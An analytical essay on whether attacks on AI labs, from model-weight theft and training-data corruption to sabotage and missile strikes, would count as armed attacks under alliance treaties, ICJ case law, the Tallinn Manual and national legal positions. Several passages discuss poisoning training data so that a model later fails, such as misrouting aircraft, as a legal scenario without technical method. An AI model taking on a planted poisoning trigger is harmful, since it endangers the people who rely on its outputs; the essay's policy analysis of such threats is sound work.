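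In July 2024, US and Japanese ministers agreed on the importance of securing critical infrastructure and discussed closer cooperation in defensive cyber operations, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Joint Statement of the Security Consultative Committee ("2+2")* (2024). The statement's cyber section does not address armed attack.

In the summer of 2026, Japanese and US officials met in Washington and agreed to exchange assessments of hostile cyber groups, "including threats to critical infrastructure and the growing role of AI", according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *The 11th Japan-U.S. Cyber Dialogue* (2026). AI appears there as a tool for attackers and defenders, not as a possible target, and the officials did not mention Article V.

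A run of cyberattacks on Japan exposed the personal information of millions of people. On 28 October 2026 the defense ministers, Shinjiro Koizumi and Pete Hegseth, agreed to strengthen cooperation in response, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Tells U.S. of Plans to Boost Denial Defense Capabilities*. They stressed sharing information and coordinating better to prevent serious effects on daily life, the economy and both countries' security, as Europa Press' *EEUU y Japón refuerzan la cooperación cibernética* reported. The agreement suggests that in practice the allies respond to large data thefts with closer cooperation, which makes it seem less likely that they would apply Article V to stolen model weights.

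A Japanese government defending the 2019 sentence could at least point out that it dates from Donald Trump's first term. His officials therefore could not dismiss it as a predecessor's policy, as they might NATO's words on cumulative attacks.

### Australia came first, with a weaker promise

Bosack called the 2019 statement the first such guarantee the United States had given in a bilateral alliance, but the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, said it echoed earlier agreements, including one with Australia in 2011. Which description is right depends on what the Australian text promised.

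The joint statement by Australia and the United States was based on ANZUS, the 1951 security treaty between those two countries and New Zealand. Before its publication, a senior American defense official said it would declare that the treaty "applies to cyber space", according to Stewart (2011), in *Cyber threats added to US-Australia defense treaty*. The published sentence, quoted in full in Australian Defence Magazine's *Australia and US strengthen collaboration on cyber security*, is more modest. It says that if a cyberattack threatened the "territorial integrity, political independence or security" of either country, the two "would consult together and determine appropriate options".

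Those trigger words come from Article III of ANZUS, the consultation clause. The duty to act against an armed attack is in Article IV, which the 2011 sentence does not mention. Bosack was therefore right that the Japanese guarantee was new in kind. But the 2011 sentence does not require an armed attack, so the theft of an Australian lab's weights would fit it much more easily than the 2019 one.

Australia has since made a stronger statement with New Zealand, its other ANZUS partner. In August 2024 the two countries' prime ministers said that a cyberattack on either country could, "depending on its nature", constitute an attack under Article IV of the ANZUS treaty, Cyber Daily reported. The United States did not join that statement. When American and Australian ministers met in December 2025, they pledged money to improve cyber resilience in Southeast Asia and the Pacific, according to the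 Australian Department of Defence's *Joint Fact Sheet on Australia-U.S. Ministerial Consultations (AUSMIN) 2025* (2025).

### Other commitments compared

The table sets the US–Japan and ANZUS texts beside seven other commitments. "Trigger" means the event that brings the main promise into play.

| Commitment | Trigger | Where | What the parties owe | Cyber or infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
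| US–Japan treaty, 1960 | Armed attack | Territories under Japan's administration | Act to meet the common danger, under each constitution | 2019: a cyberattack could be an armed attack |
| ANZUS, 1951 | Armed attack | The Pacific area | Act to meet the common danger, under each constitution | 2011 (US, Australia): consult after a threatening cyberattack. 2024 (Australia, New Zealand): a cyberattack could fall under Article IV |
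| US–South Korea treaty, 1953 | Armed attack | Territories under either party's administrative control, in the Pacific area | Act to meet the common danger, under each constitution | 2023: agreement to discuss how the treaty applies in cyberspace |
| US–Philippines treaty, 1951 | Armed attack | Home territory; Pacific islands; forces, public vessels and aircraft in the Pacific | Act to meet the common danger, under each constitution | 2023 guidelines: cyber threats and infrastructure, as matters for cooperation |
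| EU Treaty, Article 42(7) | Armed aggression | A member's territory | Aid and assistance by all the means in their power | Neither |
| US–Bahrain agreement, 2023 | External aggression, or the threat of it | Either country | Meet at once at senior level and decide on a response | Neither in the trigger |
| US executive order on Qatar, 2025 | Armed attack | Qatar's territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure | American measures, including military ones if necessary | Critical infrastructure, but not cyber |
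| Saudi–Pakistani pact, 2025 | Any aggression | Either country | Treat it as aggression against both | Neither in the joint statement |
| UK–German treaty, 2025 | Armed attack | No limit in the assistance clause | Assist, including by military means | Neither in the assistance clause |

"Aggression" may not be much broader than "armed attack". The UN General Assembly defined aggression in 1974 as a state's use of armed force against another state, which would leave out most hacking. In the EU's case the difference nearly disappears, because the French text of the UN Charter uses *agression armée* where the English has "armed attack". The Saudi–Pakistani wording is harder to interpret. On signing, the two governments published a joint statement that aggression against either would be considered aggression against both, but they did not publish the agreement itself, so outsiders could not check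 it for definitions or exceptions.

The European commitments have the strongest wording. Under Article 42(7), EU members owe each other "aid and assistance by all the means in their power", while a NATO ally owes what "it deems necessary". The article softens this by protecting the special defense policies of certain members, mainly the neutral ones, and by leaving NATO as the foundation of collective defense for members that belong to it. The UK–German clause is short and firm, but both countries already owe each other help under the North Atlantic Treaty, so it would matter mainly if NATO were divided.

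American promises in the Gulf differ in legal form as well as in wording. Bahrain has a signed agreement, which the Senate did not approve as a treaty. Qatar has an executive order, which any president can revoke. The order is the only text in the table whose trigger names critical infrastructure, but the attack must still be an armed one, which limits how much this wording helps. Under the order, an American official could not argue that a strike on a power station doesn't count because it missed the government and the army. The same would be true of a data center if it counts as critical infrastructure, which the order does not say.

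### What this would mean for a lab in Tokyo, Seoul, Paris or the Gulf

All of these texts would cover a foreign state's missile strike on a lab in the protected territory. The wording starts to matter with less overt attacks, such as sabotage or cyberattacks.

Japan would have its best argument if hackers had physically ruined a computing cluster. It could quote the 2019 declaration, and the United States would have to discuss the facts because it has already accepted that a cyberattack can be an armed attack. The argument would be more doubtful if hackers had only wiped systems. If they had stolen model weights, Japan would do better to request consultations under Article IV than to claim an armed attack.

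The US treaty with South Korea is less settled on cyberattacks than the one with Japan. In April 2023 South Korea's president and Joe Biden agreed only to begin discussing how their treaty applies in cyberspace, so after a cyberattack on a Seoul lab the two governments could end up arguing about whether the treaty covers such attacks as well as about what happened. When the Senate approved the treaty, it also recorded the American understanding that the duty to help arises only from an *external* armed attack. If a foreign service paid South Koreans through middlemen to set fire to a lab, Washington could question whether the attack was external. The treaty's consultation clause also refers to a threat from "external armed attack", which makes it narrower than Japan's or NATO's and a poor fit for theft.

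If a lab in Paris were attacked, France could invoke either NATO's Article 5 or the EU's Article 42(7). Article 5 would bring in the United States, and NATO has issued statements on cyberattacks and hybrid warfare for a decade. The text of Article 42(7) mentions neither, but members owe help without a collective decision, and an American refusal would not affect that duty. France invoked Article 42(7) instead of Article 5 after the terrorist attacks in Paris in November 2015, then asked its partners one by one for what it needed. It might do the same if a data center were burned and the United States hesitated. Its European partners could send investigators, technicians and air defenses, but they could not replace American intelligence or long-range strike forces.

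In the Gulf, protection varies by country. A lab in Doha could point to the order's explicit reference to critical infrastructure, for as long as the order stands. Bahrain, where Iran's drones hit an Amazon data center in March 2026, could demand an immediate senior meeting with the Americans, even over a threat of aggression, but the agreement leaves the response to be decided at that meeting. Saudi Arabia could call on Pakistan, whose help would be more useful against an army than against hackers. The United Arab Emirates, which Iran's drones also hit, is not a party to any of the texts in the table. Its data centers may hold American chips and belong to American companies, but that gives it no right to American help under these commitments.

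## How much harm makes an armed attack?

The treaties that promise help after an armed attack don't specify how much harm such an attack has to do. Lawyers rely mainly on two judgments of the International Court of Justice, one about guerrilla warfare in Central America and the other about shipping in the Persian Gulf. Governments have spent more than a decade working out how the test in those judgments applies to hacking. They agree that a cyberattack that crashed airliners would be an armed attack, but they agree much less about the harm an AI lab is likely to suffer, which is mostly lost money and time.

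### The Nicaragua judgment

In a 1986 judgment, the International Court of Justice had to decide how grave an act must be before one state may use force to defend another. An ally would face the same question after an attack on a lab. Nicaragua had brought the case against the United States, which in the early 1980s armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The United States was also responsible for mines in Nicaraguan waters and for attacks on ports, oil installations and a naval base. It argued that it was defending El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica, which it accused Nicaragua of attacking by arming Salvadoran rebels and raiding across borders.

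The judges separated "the most grave forms of the use of force (those constituting an armed attack)" from less grave ones. They then gave a test for cases where a state sends armed bands into another country instead of its own army. Such an operation is an armed attack if its "scale and effects" would have made it one had regular soldiers carried it out. It is not an armed attack if the same action by soldiers would have been "a mere frontier incident". Lawyers now apply "scale and effects" to every kind of attack, but the judges first used the phrase for fighters acting on a state's behalf, so it fits hired arsonists well. How closely the state must direct such people is a separate question.

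The judges gave no figures, but they classified some examples. Supplying weapons or logistical support to rebels is not an armed attack, though it may be a lesser use of force. Merely funding rebels is an unlawful intervention but not a use of force. The mining and the attacks on ports and oil installations broke the ban on force. An oil installation is the closest thing in the case to a data center, so a covert raid that wrecked a cluster would almost certainly be a use of force. The judges did not need to decide whether the raids on Nicaragua were also armed attacks, because the question before them was whether Nicaragua had committed one.

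The most important passage for allies concerns acts that fall short of an armed attack. The judges held that states have no right of "collective" armed response to such acts, but deliberately left open what the victim itself might do. If a foreign intelligence service did minor damage to a lab near Paris, France might have some room to respond with force, but under this ruling the United States would have none.

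Timing also counted against the United States. El Salvador publicly declared itself the victim of an armed attack in August 1984, about three years after the American operations began, and the judges took the delay as a sign that it had not considered itself under armed attack in 1981. They also found the American measures unnecessary because they started months after El Salvador had repelled the rebels' main offensive. If a lab discovered an intrusion only months later, an ally would struggle to show that using force was still self-defense, however grave the harm.

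### Oil Platforms

The *Oil Platforms* case arose from the Iran-Iraq War. In October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a US-flagged Kuwaiti tanker, and injured six of its crew. The US Navy responded by attacking two Iranian oil platforms, nearly destroying one and severely damaging the other. In April 1988 the American warship *Samuel B. Roberts* struck a mine, which injured ten sailors, and the navy responded by attacking two more platform complexes. The International Court of Justice (2003) rejected the American claim of self-defense for both responses, largely because the United States had not proved that Iran fired the missile or laid the mine.

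The judges did not, however, rule out that "the mining of a single military vessel might be sufficient" to allow self-defense, even though the mine had killed nobody. A serious attack on one valuable target could therefore be enough, even without mass casualties. The ruling is a weaker precedent for attacks on AI labs, because a warship belongs to a state's armed forces and an AI cluster usually belongs to a company.

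The United States also argued that the attack on the tanker was part of a pattern that included mines hitting other ships and shots at its helicopters. The judges asked whether the attack on the tanker was an armed attack "either in itself or in combination with" the other incidents, and found that they fell short "even taken cumulatively". In 1986 they had similarly asked whether raids into Honduras and Costa Rica amounted to an armed attack "singly or collectively", but had too little information to decide. Supporters of accumulation read these passages as accepting that smaller incidents can add up to an armed attack, though the judges may only have been rejecting an argument that failed either way. They have never found that a series of smaller incidents did add up to one.

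The judges also considered whether the attacks had a specific target. They saw no evidence that Iran had laid its mines specifically to hit American ships, and they doubted that anyone could have aimed the missile at that particular tanker from more than 100 kilometers away. If targeting matters, a lab that lost its data to malicious code meant for someone else would have a weaker case than one that a foreign intelligence service had deliberately attacked.

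In *Separate Opinion of Judge Simma*, Simma (2003) argued that a state may respond to hostile military action that falls short of an armed attack with immediate and proportionate military measures, though he thought the American strikes did not qualify. His view would help a government that wanted to shoot down drones on their way to a data center, even if they could do little damage. It would not by itself allow allies to join in, because the 1986 ruling against collective responses would still apply.

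### The Tallinn Manual

The best-known attempt to apply these judgments to computers is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*, which a group of international experts published in 2017. NATO's cyber defense research center in Tallinn, the CCDCOE, had brought the first such group together. The manual's 154 rules are not legally binding (Congressional Research Service, *Use of Force in Cyberspace*, 2024), but governments do cite the manual. Germany, for instance, has endorsed its rule on self-defense.

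Under Rule 69, quoted in CCDCOE's *Use of force*, a cyber operation is a use of force when its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one. Under Rule 71, scale and effects also determine whether a cyber operation is an armed attack. The Court had used this test to distinguish armed attacks from frontier incidents, and the experts extended it to the lower threshold, use of force, without setting a number for either threshold.

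To help with the lower cutoff, the experts listed eight factors that governments would probably weigh:

- Severity is the harm to people and property.
- Immediacy is how soon the harm follows.
- Directness is how short the chain is between the operation and the harm.
- Invasiveness is how far the attacker got into systems that were meant to be secure.
- Measurability is how easily the victim can put a figure on the damage.
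- Military character is the operation's connection with armed forces.
- State involvement is how closely a government took part.
- Presumptive legality is whether the act belongs to a type that international law generally leaves alone, such as espionage or propaganda.

Destroying a cluster would score high on severity, directness and measurability. Stealing model weights would be extremely invasive, but it does no physical harm and looks like ordinary espionage. Corrupting training data would score low on immediacy, directness and measurability, because the harm comes months later, through a model that other people built and chose to use. Norway has adopted almost all of these factors and added the nature of the target, with critical infrastructure as its example. That addition would help the case of a lab whose government had already designated it as critical.

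### Where governments disagree

By early 2026, 27 of NATO's 32 members had published a position on the law of cyber operations, ten of them only through a joint EU declaration. This count comes from ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, which summarizes a paper by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu for the Tallinn center. Turkey is one of the five members without a position. The 27 all judge a cyber operation by its effects rather than its means. Kasper and Veersalu caution that a government's silence on a point does not mean it agrees with the others.

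States disagree mainly about whether harm without physical damage can count as an armed attack. Finland takes the strictest line among the national positions reproduced in CCDCOE's *Self-defence*, writing in 2020 that an attack "must have caused death, injury or substantial material damage". Switzerland, which is outside NATO, has a similar standard. The United Kingdom, Denmark and Poland also describe deaths and physical destruction, but they don't say that only such harm counts.

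Other governments accept that loss of function could be enough. Singapore gives the example of a "sustained and long-term outage" of its critical infrastructure that injures nobody and breaks nothing. Italy counts disruption of critical infrastructure. Norway includes an operation that "severely damages or disables" a country's critical infrastructure or functions. Ireland thinks that only an exceptional cyber operation could be an armed attack, but accepts that one could conceivably qualify by disabling computer networks without damaging them. Because most of these texts refer to critical infrastructure, a government would have to show that the lab itself was critical infrastructure, or that essential services stopped working when the lab did. Estonia observed in 2019 that serious harm becomes easier to cause as societies become more digital. That would support such a claim in a country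 whose hospitals or tax offices ran on the lab's model.

France goes furthest in counting economic harm toward an armed attack. It stated in 2019 that a cyberattack could qualify if it killed many people or did "considerable physical or economic damage". A lab's loss of hundreds of millions of dollars might fall short, even though that phrase alone seems to cover it, because France's examples are much larger, such as an infrastructure failure that paralyzes "whole swathes of the country's activity". France also excludes effects that are limited or reversible. The French economy produces more than $3 trillion a year, so losing an $800 million cluster would be less than 0.03 percent of a year's output.

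The Netherlands was more cautious the same year, seeing no international consensus that an attack could qualify if it caused very serious non-material harm but no deaths, damage or destruction. Finland thought that whether the collapse of a financial system could qualify "merits further consideration". Norway accepts that widespread economic effects may make an operation a use of force, but does not say that economic harm alone could make it an armed attack. France's reading of economic harm is therefore a minority position, and even France would struggle to apply it to an attack on a single company.

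Governments that discuss accumulation attach conditions to it. France would add up cyberattacks that are coordinated and come from the same entity or from several acting in concert. Singapore has nearly the same condition, but it also allows cyberattacks to be combined with physical ones. The French text is narrower because it mentions physical operations only where these are already an armed attack. Suppose that within a year one foreign intelligence service corrupted a lab's data, wiped its storage and paid someone to start a small fire at its substation. All three would count toward the total under Singapore's text, but the fire would be hard to include under France's.

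Supporters of accumulation, or counting small attacks together, argue that without it an attacker could divide one large operation into pieces and never face a forcible response. Opponents argue that it could let a long enough list of small wrongs justify a war. The two judgments of the International Court of Justice do not settle the matter.

Unlike most other governments, the United States does not separate the use of force from armed attack, and holds that any unlawful use of force permits self-defense. CCDCOE calls this an outlier position, and the State Department's acting legal adviser, Richard Visek, acknowledged in 2024 that many states disagree with it. The United States argues that a gap between the two thresholds leaves the victim of a small attack unable to defend itself and so invites more such attacks. Finland argues for keeping the gap because the UN Charter is meant to prevent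 escalation.

The American view would make a limited difference to an ally's lab. If saboteurs did moderate physical damage to a cluster in France, American lawyers could call it an armed attack while French lawyers were still asking whether it was grave enough. The positions could be reversed if the harm were economic rather than physical, because France is more willing than the United States to count economic damage. Under the State Department's 2012 position, which the Congressional Research Service (2023) described as still in effect, operations that cause death, injury or significant destruction would probably be uses of force. The examples were a nuclear meltdown, flooding from an opened dam and plane crashes, all of which involve physical harm.

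Japan's published position gives the least guidance. It stated in 2021 that a state may defend itself when a cyber operation constitutes an armed attack, but didn't indicate what would make it one. Germany is more open about why exact thresholds are rare. It calls the assessment of whether an operation is an armed attack a political decision within the framework of international law that considers the strategic context as well as the technical facts. A German government could therefore treat the same damage to a lab differently in a calm year and during a confrontation with Russia.

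### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, malware that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz by interfering with their control equipment. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have not admitted responsibility. It is the best-known case of a cyber operation breaking machinery in another country, and so the nearest precedent for an attack that ruins an AI cluster's chips or cooling equipment.

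Lawyers often call Stuxnet a use of force because its effects were comparable to those of a physical attack. Few would hesitate to use the term if agents had entered the plant and smashed the centrifuges by hand, and under Rule 69 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0 it makes no difference that the agents used code. The first Tallinn Manual reports that some of its experts thought the damage was great enough to count as an armed attack.

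No state has claimed even that a cyberattack against it broke the ban on force, according to the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen in Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*. By making that claim, Iran would have drawn attention to its own weakness and faced pressure to retaliate. Other governments may want to keep the option of similar operations for themselves. These motives are guesses, but the absence of claims is well documented. France noted in 2019 that no state had yet categorized a cyberattack against it as an armed attack. A national position quoted by CCDCOE also notes that no state is known to have claimed a breach of the ban on force, and treats this as a reason for caution about comparing cyberattacks with physical attacks. A government that called hackers' destruction of a cluster an armed attack could cite many legal texts in support, but no earlier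 case of a state making that claim.

### Is corrupting training data a use of force?

In their book chapter *"Attacking" Big Data*, Corn and Jensen (2023) also consider the second of the six cases, but from the attacker's side. They discuss whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data that China uses to develop AI. They conclude that such operations would probably not be a use of force, in which case the question of self-defense would not arise. They liken cyber sabotage to espionage, because no rule of international law makes either one wrongful in itself. An operation might still be an unlawful intervention if it was meant to coerce the other state. The same law applies to China, so if Corn and Jensen are right, China could corrupt the data of an American or French lab without using force in the legal sense.

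The argument is convincing in the ordinary case, where an intruder alters a data set. No one is hurt and no machine breaks, but the lab loses the cost of the training run and some months of work. None of the national positions on self-defense treats such a loss to one company as an armed attack, and Corn and Jensen only need to show that it falls below the lower threshold.

The argument is weaker when the corrupted model later causes damage. INSS (2026), an Israeli research institute, warns that poisoned data can reach governments and armies through routine practices such as scraping public data sets and reusing open-source models, and that the eventual user may never see the original manipulation. If the model helped to route aircraft and the attacker had trained it to fail, people could die a year after the intrusion. New Zealand would count "intended or reasonably expected consequential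 impacts" when deciding whether an operation was a use of force, and Germany counts deaths that follow indirectly. Under either approach, the deaths would count despite the delay.

Corn and Jensen write that in the early 1980s the United States supplied the Soviet Union with sabotaged software that eventually led to a major pipeline disaster. Altering the code harmed nobody at the time, but a lawyer who judges operations by their effects would still have to consider the disaster. The same would be true of poisoned data that caused an explosion.

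France has stated that penetrating military systems to compromise its defenses could be a use of force even without physical damage. Corrupting a model built for the French armed forces, which have a contract with Mistral, would come close to that description, especially if the attacker wanted the model to fail in combat. But France treats only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks.

Corn and Jensen are therefore probably right about data corruption that only slows a lab down, but their conclusion is doubtful when the attacker intends the finished model to cause deaths or disable a country's defenses. Little other legal work addresses this question. In Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), the organizer of a conference on AI and the law of armed conflict said that none of the submitted proposals mentioned data poisoning.

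### The six cases under the test

The table applies the test to a lab in an allied country with an $800 million cluster, about the size of Mistral's near Paris. The losses are hypothetical but chosen to be plausible for a lab of that size, and we assume that a foreign state has been shown to be responsible. The verdict is what most governments' published positions would support.

| Case | Assumed cost | Deaths | Delay to the lab | Armed attack? |
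|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Theft of model weights | $500 million spent on training a model that a rival now has | None | None | No |
| 2. Corruption of training data | $300 million | None | 8 months | No |
| 3. Wiped or disabled systems | $200 million | None | 4 months | No |
| 4. Cyber operation that ruins the cluster | $800 million | None | 12 months | Contested |
| 5. Arson by hired agents that destroys the cluster | $800 million | One guard | 12 months | Contested |
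| 6. Missile strike that destroys the cluster | $800 million | Four staff | 12 months | Clearly yes |

**Theft of model weights.** The $500 million measures what the rival saved, and none of the national positions counts an enemy's gain as damage to the victim. Deaths would change the answer only if the thief later used the model to attack someone, and then the later act would be the armed attack. Military use of the model would make the theft more alarming but not more violent. If the thief broke into French military systems to get the weights, and did so to weaken France's defenses, France could argue that this was a use of force, but it would still fall short of an armed attack.

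**Corruption of training data.** If the lab caught the problem before release, it would have lost only money and time. Deaths are the fact most likely to change the verdict that this is not an armed attack. If the model went into service and misdirected ambulances or aircraft, and the attacker had intended this or could have foreseen it, the case would become contested. The dispute would be over whether the attack caused the deaths directly enough, since the attacker could blame the lab for failing to check its data and the hospital for relying on the model. The same dispute would arise over loss of function if an attacker used the model to bring down a power grid for weeks.

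**Wiped or disabled systems.** A four-month delay at one company is a serious commercial loss, but the machines are undamaged and the lab can rebuild what it lost. France would probably regard the effects as limited and reversible. States would disagree about whether this was an armed attack if the lab's computers also ran services the country depended on and those services stayed down for weeks. Singapore, Italy and Norway accept that disabling critical infrastructure may qualify, whereas Finland would require physical harm. If the same malware also shut down part of the power grid and patients died in hospitals without electricity, almost every published position would support calling it an armed attack.

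**A cyber operation that ruins the cluster.** This is the hardest of the six cases. The damage is physical, large and easy to measure. Poland's position mentions "destruction of property of significant value", and Denmark's example is interference with a power station that causes serious physical damage. Both would support France if it claimed an armed attack. The claim would be weaker because nobody has died, the loss is confined to one building, and no state has made such a claim about Stuxnet or any other cyber operation. Several staff deaths would probably settle the matter in France's favor, as would damage that spread from the cluster's electrical systems to the public grid and caused a long blackout. If the cluster ran planning software for the army, it would also be more like the warship in Oil Platforms. The United States would find it hard to object that the harm was too small,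 because it treats any unlawful use of force as an armed attack and has counted significant destruction by cyber means as force since 2012.

**Arson or bombing by hired agents.** The Nicaragua test was designed for attacks like these, and it compares them with the same act by regular troops. If a platoon of foreign soldiers had crossed into France, burned down an $800 million site and killed a guard, few people would call it a frontier incident. The same fire set by hired agents on that state's orders should not be called one either. This is contested mainly because the judges had in mind armed bands committing "acts of armed force", and two men with a can of gasoline may not fit that phrase. Explosives, several deaths or fires at several labs on one night would bring the operation much closer to what the judges described. If the agents only scorched a transformer and the lab was running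 again in a week, most allies would treat it as sabotage below the threshold for an armed attack, although American lawyers might still call it an unlawful use of force.

Under any of the published views, a state that destroys a building in another country with a drone or missile has committed an armed attack, even if the building was empty or the lab did no military work. That conclusion is most likely to change if the strike was a mistake. If the missile was meant for a target across the border and strayed, the attacker could cite *Oil Platforms*, in which the judges considered what the weapons had been aimed at. Allies might prefer to accept that the strike was an accident, and the case would give a government that wanted to avoid a war a legal reason to do so despite the damage.

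## Does it matter that the lab is privately owned?

Companies own nearly all frontier labs, including the ones that governments rely on. The American "national security enterprise runs on AI infrastructure it does not own", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Private ownership doesn't exclude a lab from a defense treaty's protection, though an ally that wanted to stay out could misread the treaties and argue that they protect countries and not businesses. Ownership does affect how grave an attack seems, whom the attacker appears to have targeted, and how willing other governments are to respond.

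### An attack on a company or on a country?

The objection runs as follows:

1. The treaties promise help after an armed attack on one of the parties, and the parties are states.
2. A frontier lab is not part of a state. Shareholders own its buildings, chips and models.
3. An attack on property that does not belong to a state wrongs the owner, not the state.
4. An attack on a lab is therefore never an armed attack on a party, however much damage it does.

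The first two statements are true, except that a few labs are public institutes. The third is true of ordinary crime, since a thief who robs a bank in Lyon breaks French law but does not attack France. It is not true when a foreign state uses force, because that state violates the country's territory no matter who owns the building.

Article 6 of the North Atlantic Treaty and Article V of the US–Japan treaty both refer to attacks on territory, without mentioning who owns the property there. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression also includes bombarding another state's territory and makes no exception for private property. If only attacks on government property counted, a foreign air force could bomb every privately owned farm, factory and apartment block in France and it would not count as an attack on France.

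NATO's only invocation of Article 5 also followed attacks on largely private targets. The hijackers of September 2001 used the airliners of two private companies. They destroyed two towers that a public agency owned but had leased that summer to a private developer, and most of the tenants were businesses. The hijackers also hit the Pentagon, so the case doesn't show that private targets are enough by themselves. But the North Atlantic Council did not distinguish between the towers and the Pentagon when it decided that Article 5 applied.

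The Tallinn Manual concludes that a sufficiently grave cyber operation against people or property inside a state is an armed attack on that state, whether the property is governmental or private. Private ownership may seem to matter more in a cyberattack, where no soldier or missile enters the country, but the computers are still on the state's territory. Some of the Manual's experts thought that an attack with purely private motives would not give the state a right of self-defense, while others thought motives irrelevant.

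### Where ownership still counts

An attack on a company has to do more harm before it looks like an attack on a nation, because the loss falls first on shareholders and insurers and the host government has to show that it spread further. The US government could increasingly show this because it relies on AI itself. *Securing the Stack* (2026), an American Security Project report on defending data centers, says that more than 440 uses of AI in the public sector count as "high-impact", meaning that officials base significant decisions mainly on what the systems produce. Over half of federal agencies are also adopting AI agents, which act without a human operator. An attack that shut these systems down would quickly affect the government, but an attack on a cluster used only for training might not, since the finished models would keep running elsewhere.

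Private ownership also makes it harder to infer that the state was the target. A foreign army that shells a defense ministry is clearly attacking the state, but when a lab burns, the police have to consider a rival firm, an extortionist, a resentful employee and a protester as suspects. The American Security Project notes that anti-AI groups have thrown homemade explosives at data center equipment, and that Americans are more likely than foreign states to attack domestic sites physically. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee, a Saudi national, for allegedly hiding a recording device in a company conference room. According to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*, Jay Clayton, who leads the White House's AI task force, cited the case when he warned of corporate and state espionage but did not call the case state-sponsored.

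Sometimes the attacker settles the question by saying why it chose a private target, though an attacker that wants to stay hidden won't do this. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that Iran's state media claimed the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the Amazon site in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

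Political will also matters. AI companies are unpopular, and a government asking its allies to risk war would rather do so over an attack on a hospital. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) describes growing public mistrust of the labs and their data centers in the United States. Brookings reports county bans on new data centers and bills in some states for statewide bans. A leader who had campaigned against a company's cluster would find it awkward to call an attack on that cluster an attack on the nation.

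A private owner may also keep an attack secret. American data centers have no general duty to report intrusions, so the authorities and the public seldom hear of them, according to the American Security Project. A company seeking investors has reasons to repair the damage and say nothing. Its government cannot ask allies for help over an attack it doesn't know about. The task force's charter reportedly proposes examining whether labs should have a legal duty to notify the government of breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

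### What official designation changes

Many governments keep a list of critical infrastructure, the systems whose loss would seriously harm the country. In the United States, designation gives companies access to federal help, often free, including incident response, security software and tailored threat intelligence, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. It also affects which companies officials help first when resources are short.

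Designating a lab as critical infrastructure doesn't change what allies owe, because a government can't expand another country's treaty duties by adding a lab to its own list. A missile strike on a lab is an armed attack and a brief intrusion is not, whether or not the lab is designated.

Designating a lab as critical infrastructure helps a government argue that an attack on it was grave, because the legal positions of Norway, Italy and Singapore give special weight to critical infrastructure. The government could cite those positions more credibly if it had listed the lab years before the attack instead of declaring it important afterward. The listing would also make it harder for the government to dismiss the attack as the company's problem. Under a voluntary 2015 UN norm, states should not intentionally damage one another's critical infrastructure through cyber operations, and each state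 decides which of its infrastructure is critical.

Even if a government listed a private lab as critical infrastructure, its allies would not take the listing as proof that a treaty covers an attack on the lab. The American list has 16 sectors, and one of them, commercial facilities, includes shopping malls and casinos.

### Are labs and data centers on the lists?

The United States had not designated AI labs or data centers as a critical infrastructure sector by early December 2026. On 2 December the Trump administration announced an effort to strengthen the country's digital defenses. The government listed developers of "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI, separately from "our critical infrastructure providers", according to Blaze Media's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026).

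The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), did not designate AI labs as critical infrastructure either. It introduces the label "covered frontier model" for models with advanced cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The label applies to a model, not to the company that made it or the building where it runs. The order mentions critical infrastructure mainly as a user of AI, because Trump wanted rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get AI tools for defending their networks. France could not cite the order as evidence that Washington had already classed labs as vital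 infrastructure.

Data centers are partly covered by the American list of critical infrastructure sectors. In testimony to Congress, Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral, treated them as part of the communications and information technology sectors. The American Security Project finds this inadequate because no federal agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on a data center, and it wants to make data centers a 17th sector.

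Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, went further in August 2026 and proposed a new sector that would include the labs, their model weights and their chips. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told CyberScoop that he expected agencies to fight over who would lead it. It may be quicker to add labs to the existing information technology sector. Under a program that began in July, the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can add individual companies to existing sectors. Boguslaw's sources, who oppose designation, say it would serve largely to expand surveillance of the industry's critics.

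Other governments have done more to protect data centers than labs. In September 2024, the United Kingdom designated data centers as critical national infrastructure and promised their operators priority access to its security agencies. The designation covers the building where a British lab trains its models, but it does not extend to AI developers as such.

The EU's 2022 network security directive, NIS2, lists data center and cloud providers under digital infrastructure and requires them to report serious incidents. It excludes data centers that a company runs only for its own use. Mistral probably falls under the directive because it sells capacity to other firms, but a lab that used its cluster only for its own work might not.

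Japan's list of critical infrastructure, revised in 2024, has 15 sectors, including information and communications, but none specifically for AI labs or data centers. A Japanese lab would have to argue that it belongs to the information and communications sector, which was defined with telephone and internet companies in mind.

### What protection labs get today

American labs can get government help with security if they want it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed three days after the executive order, directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The agencies may share intelligence about threats, help labs vet staff and test their defenses, and strengthen the physical and cyber security of data centers. They may also give labs the kind of technical support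 that defense contractors receive. The memorandum creates no right that a company could enforce, so a lab could not use it to sue for more help than the agencies offered.

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington must treat the security of U.S. AI labs as a national responsibility, not a private business decision. If it did, American officials would find it harder to tell an ally that an attack on its lab was a commercial matter. Under the present voluntary system, they could say the lab had chosen its own level of protection.

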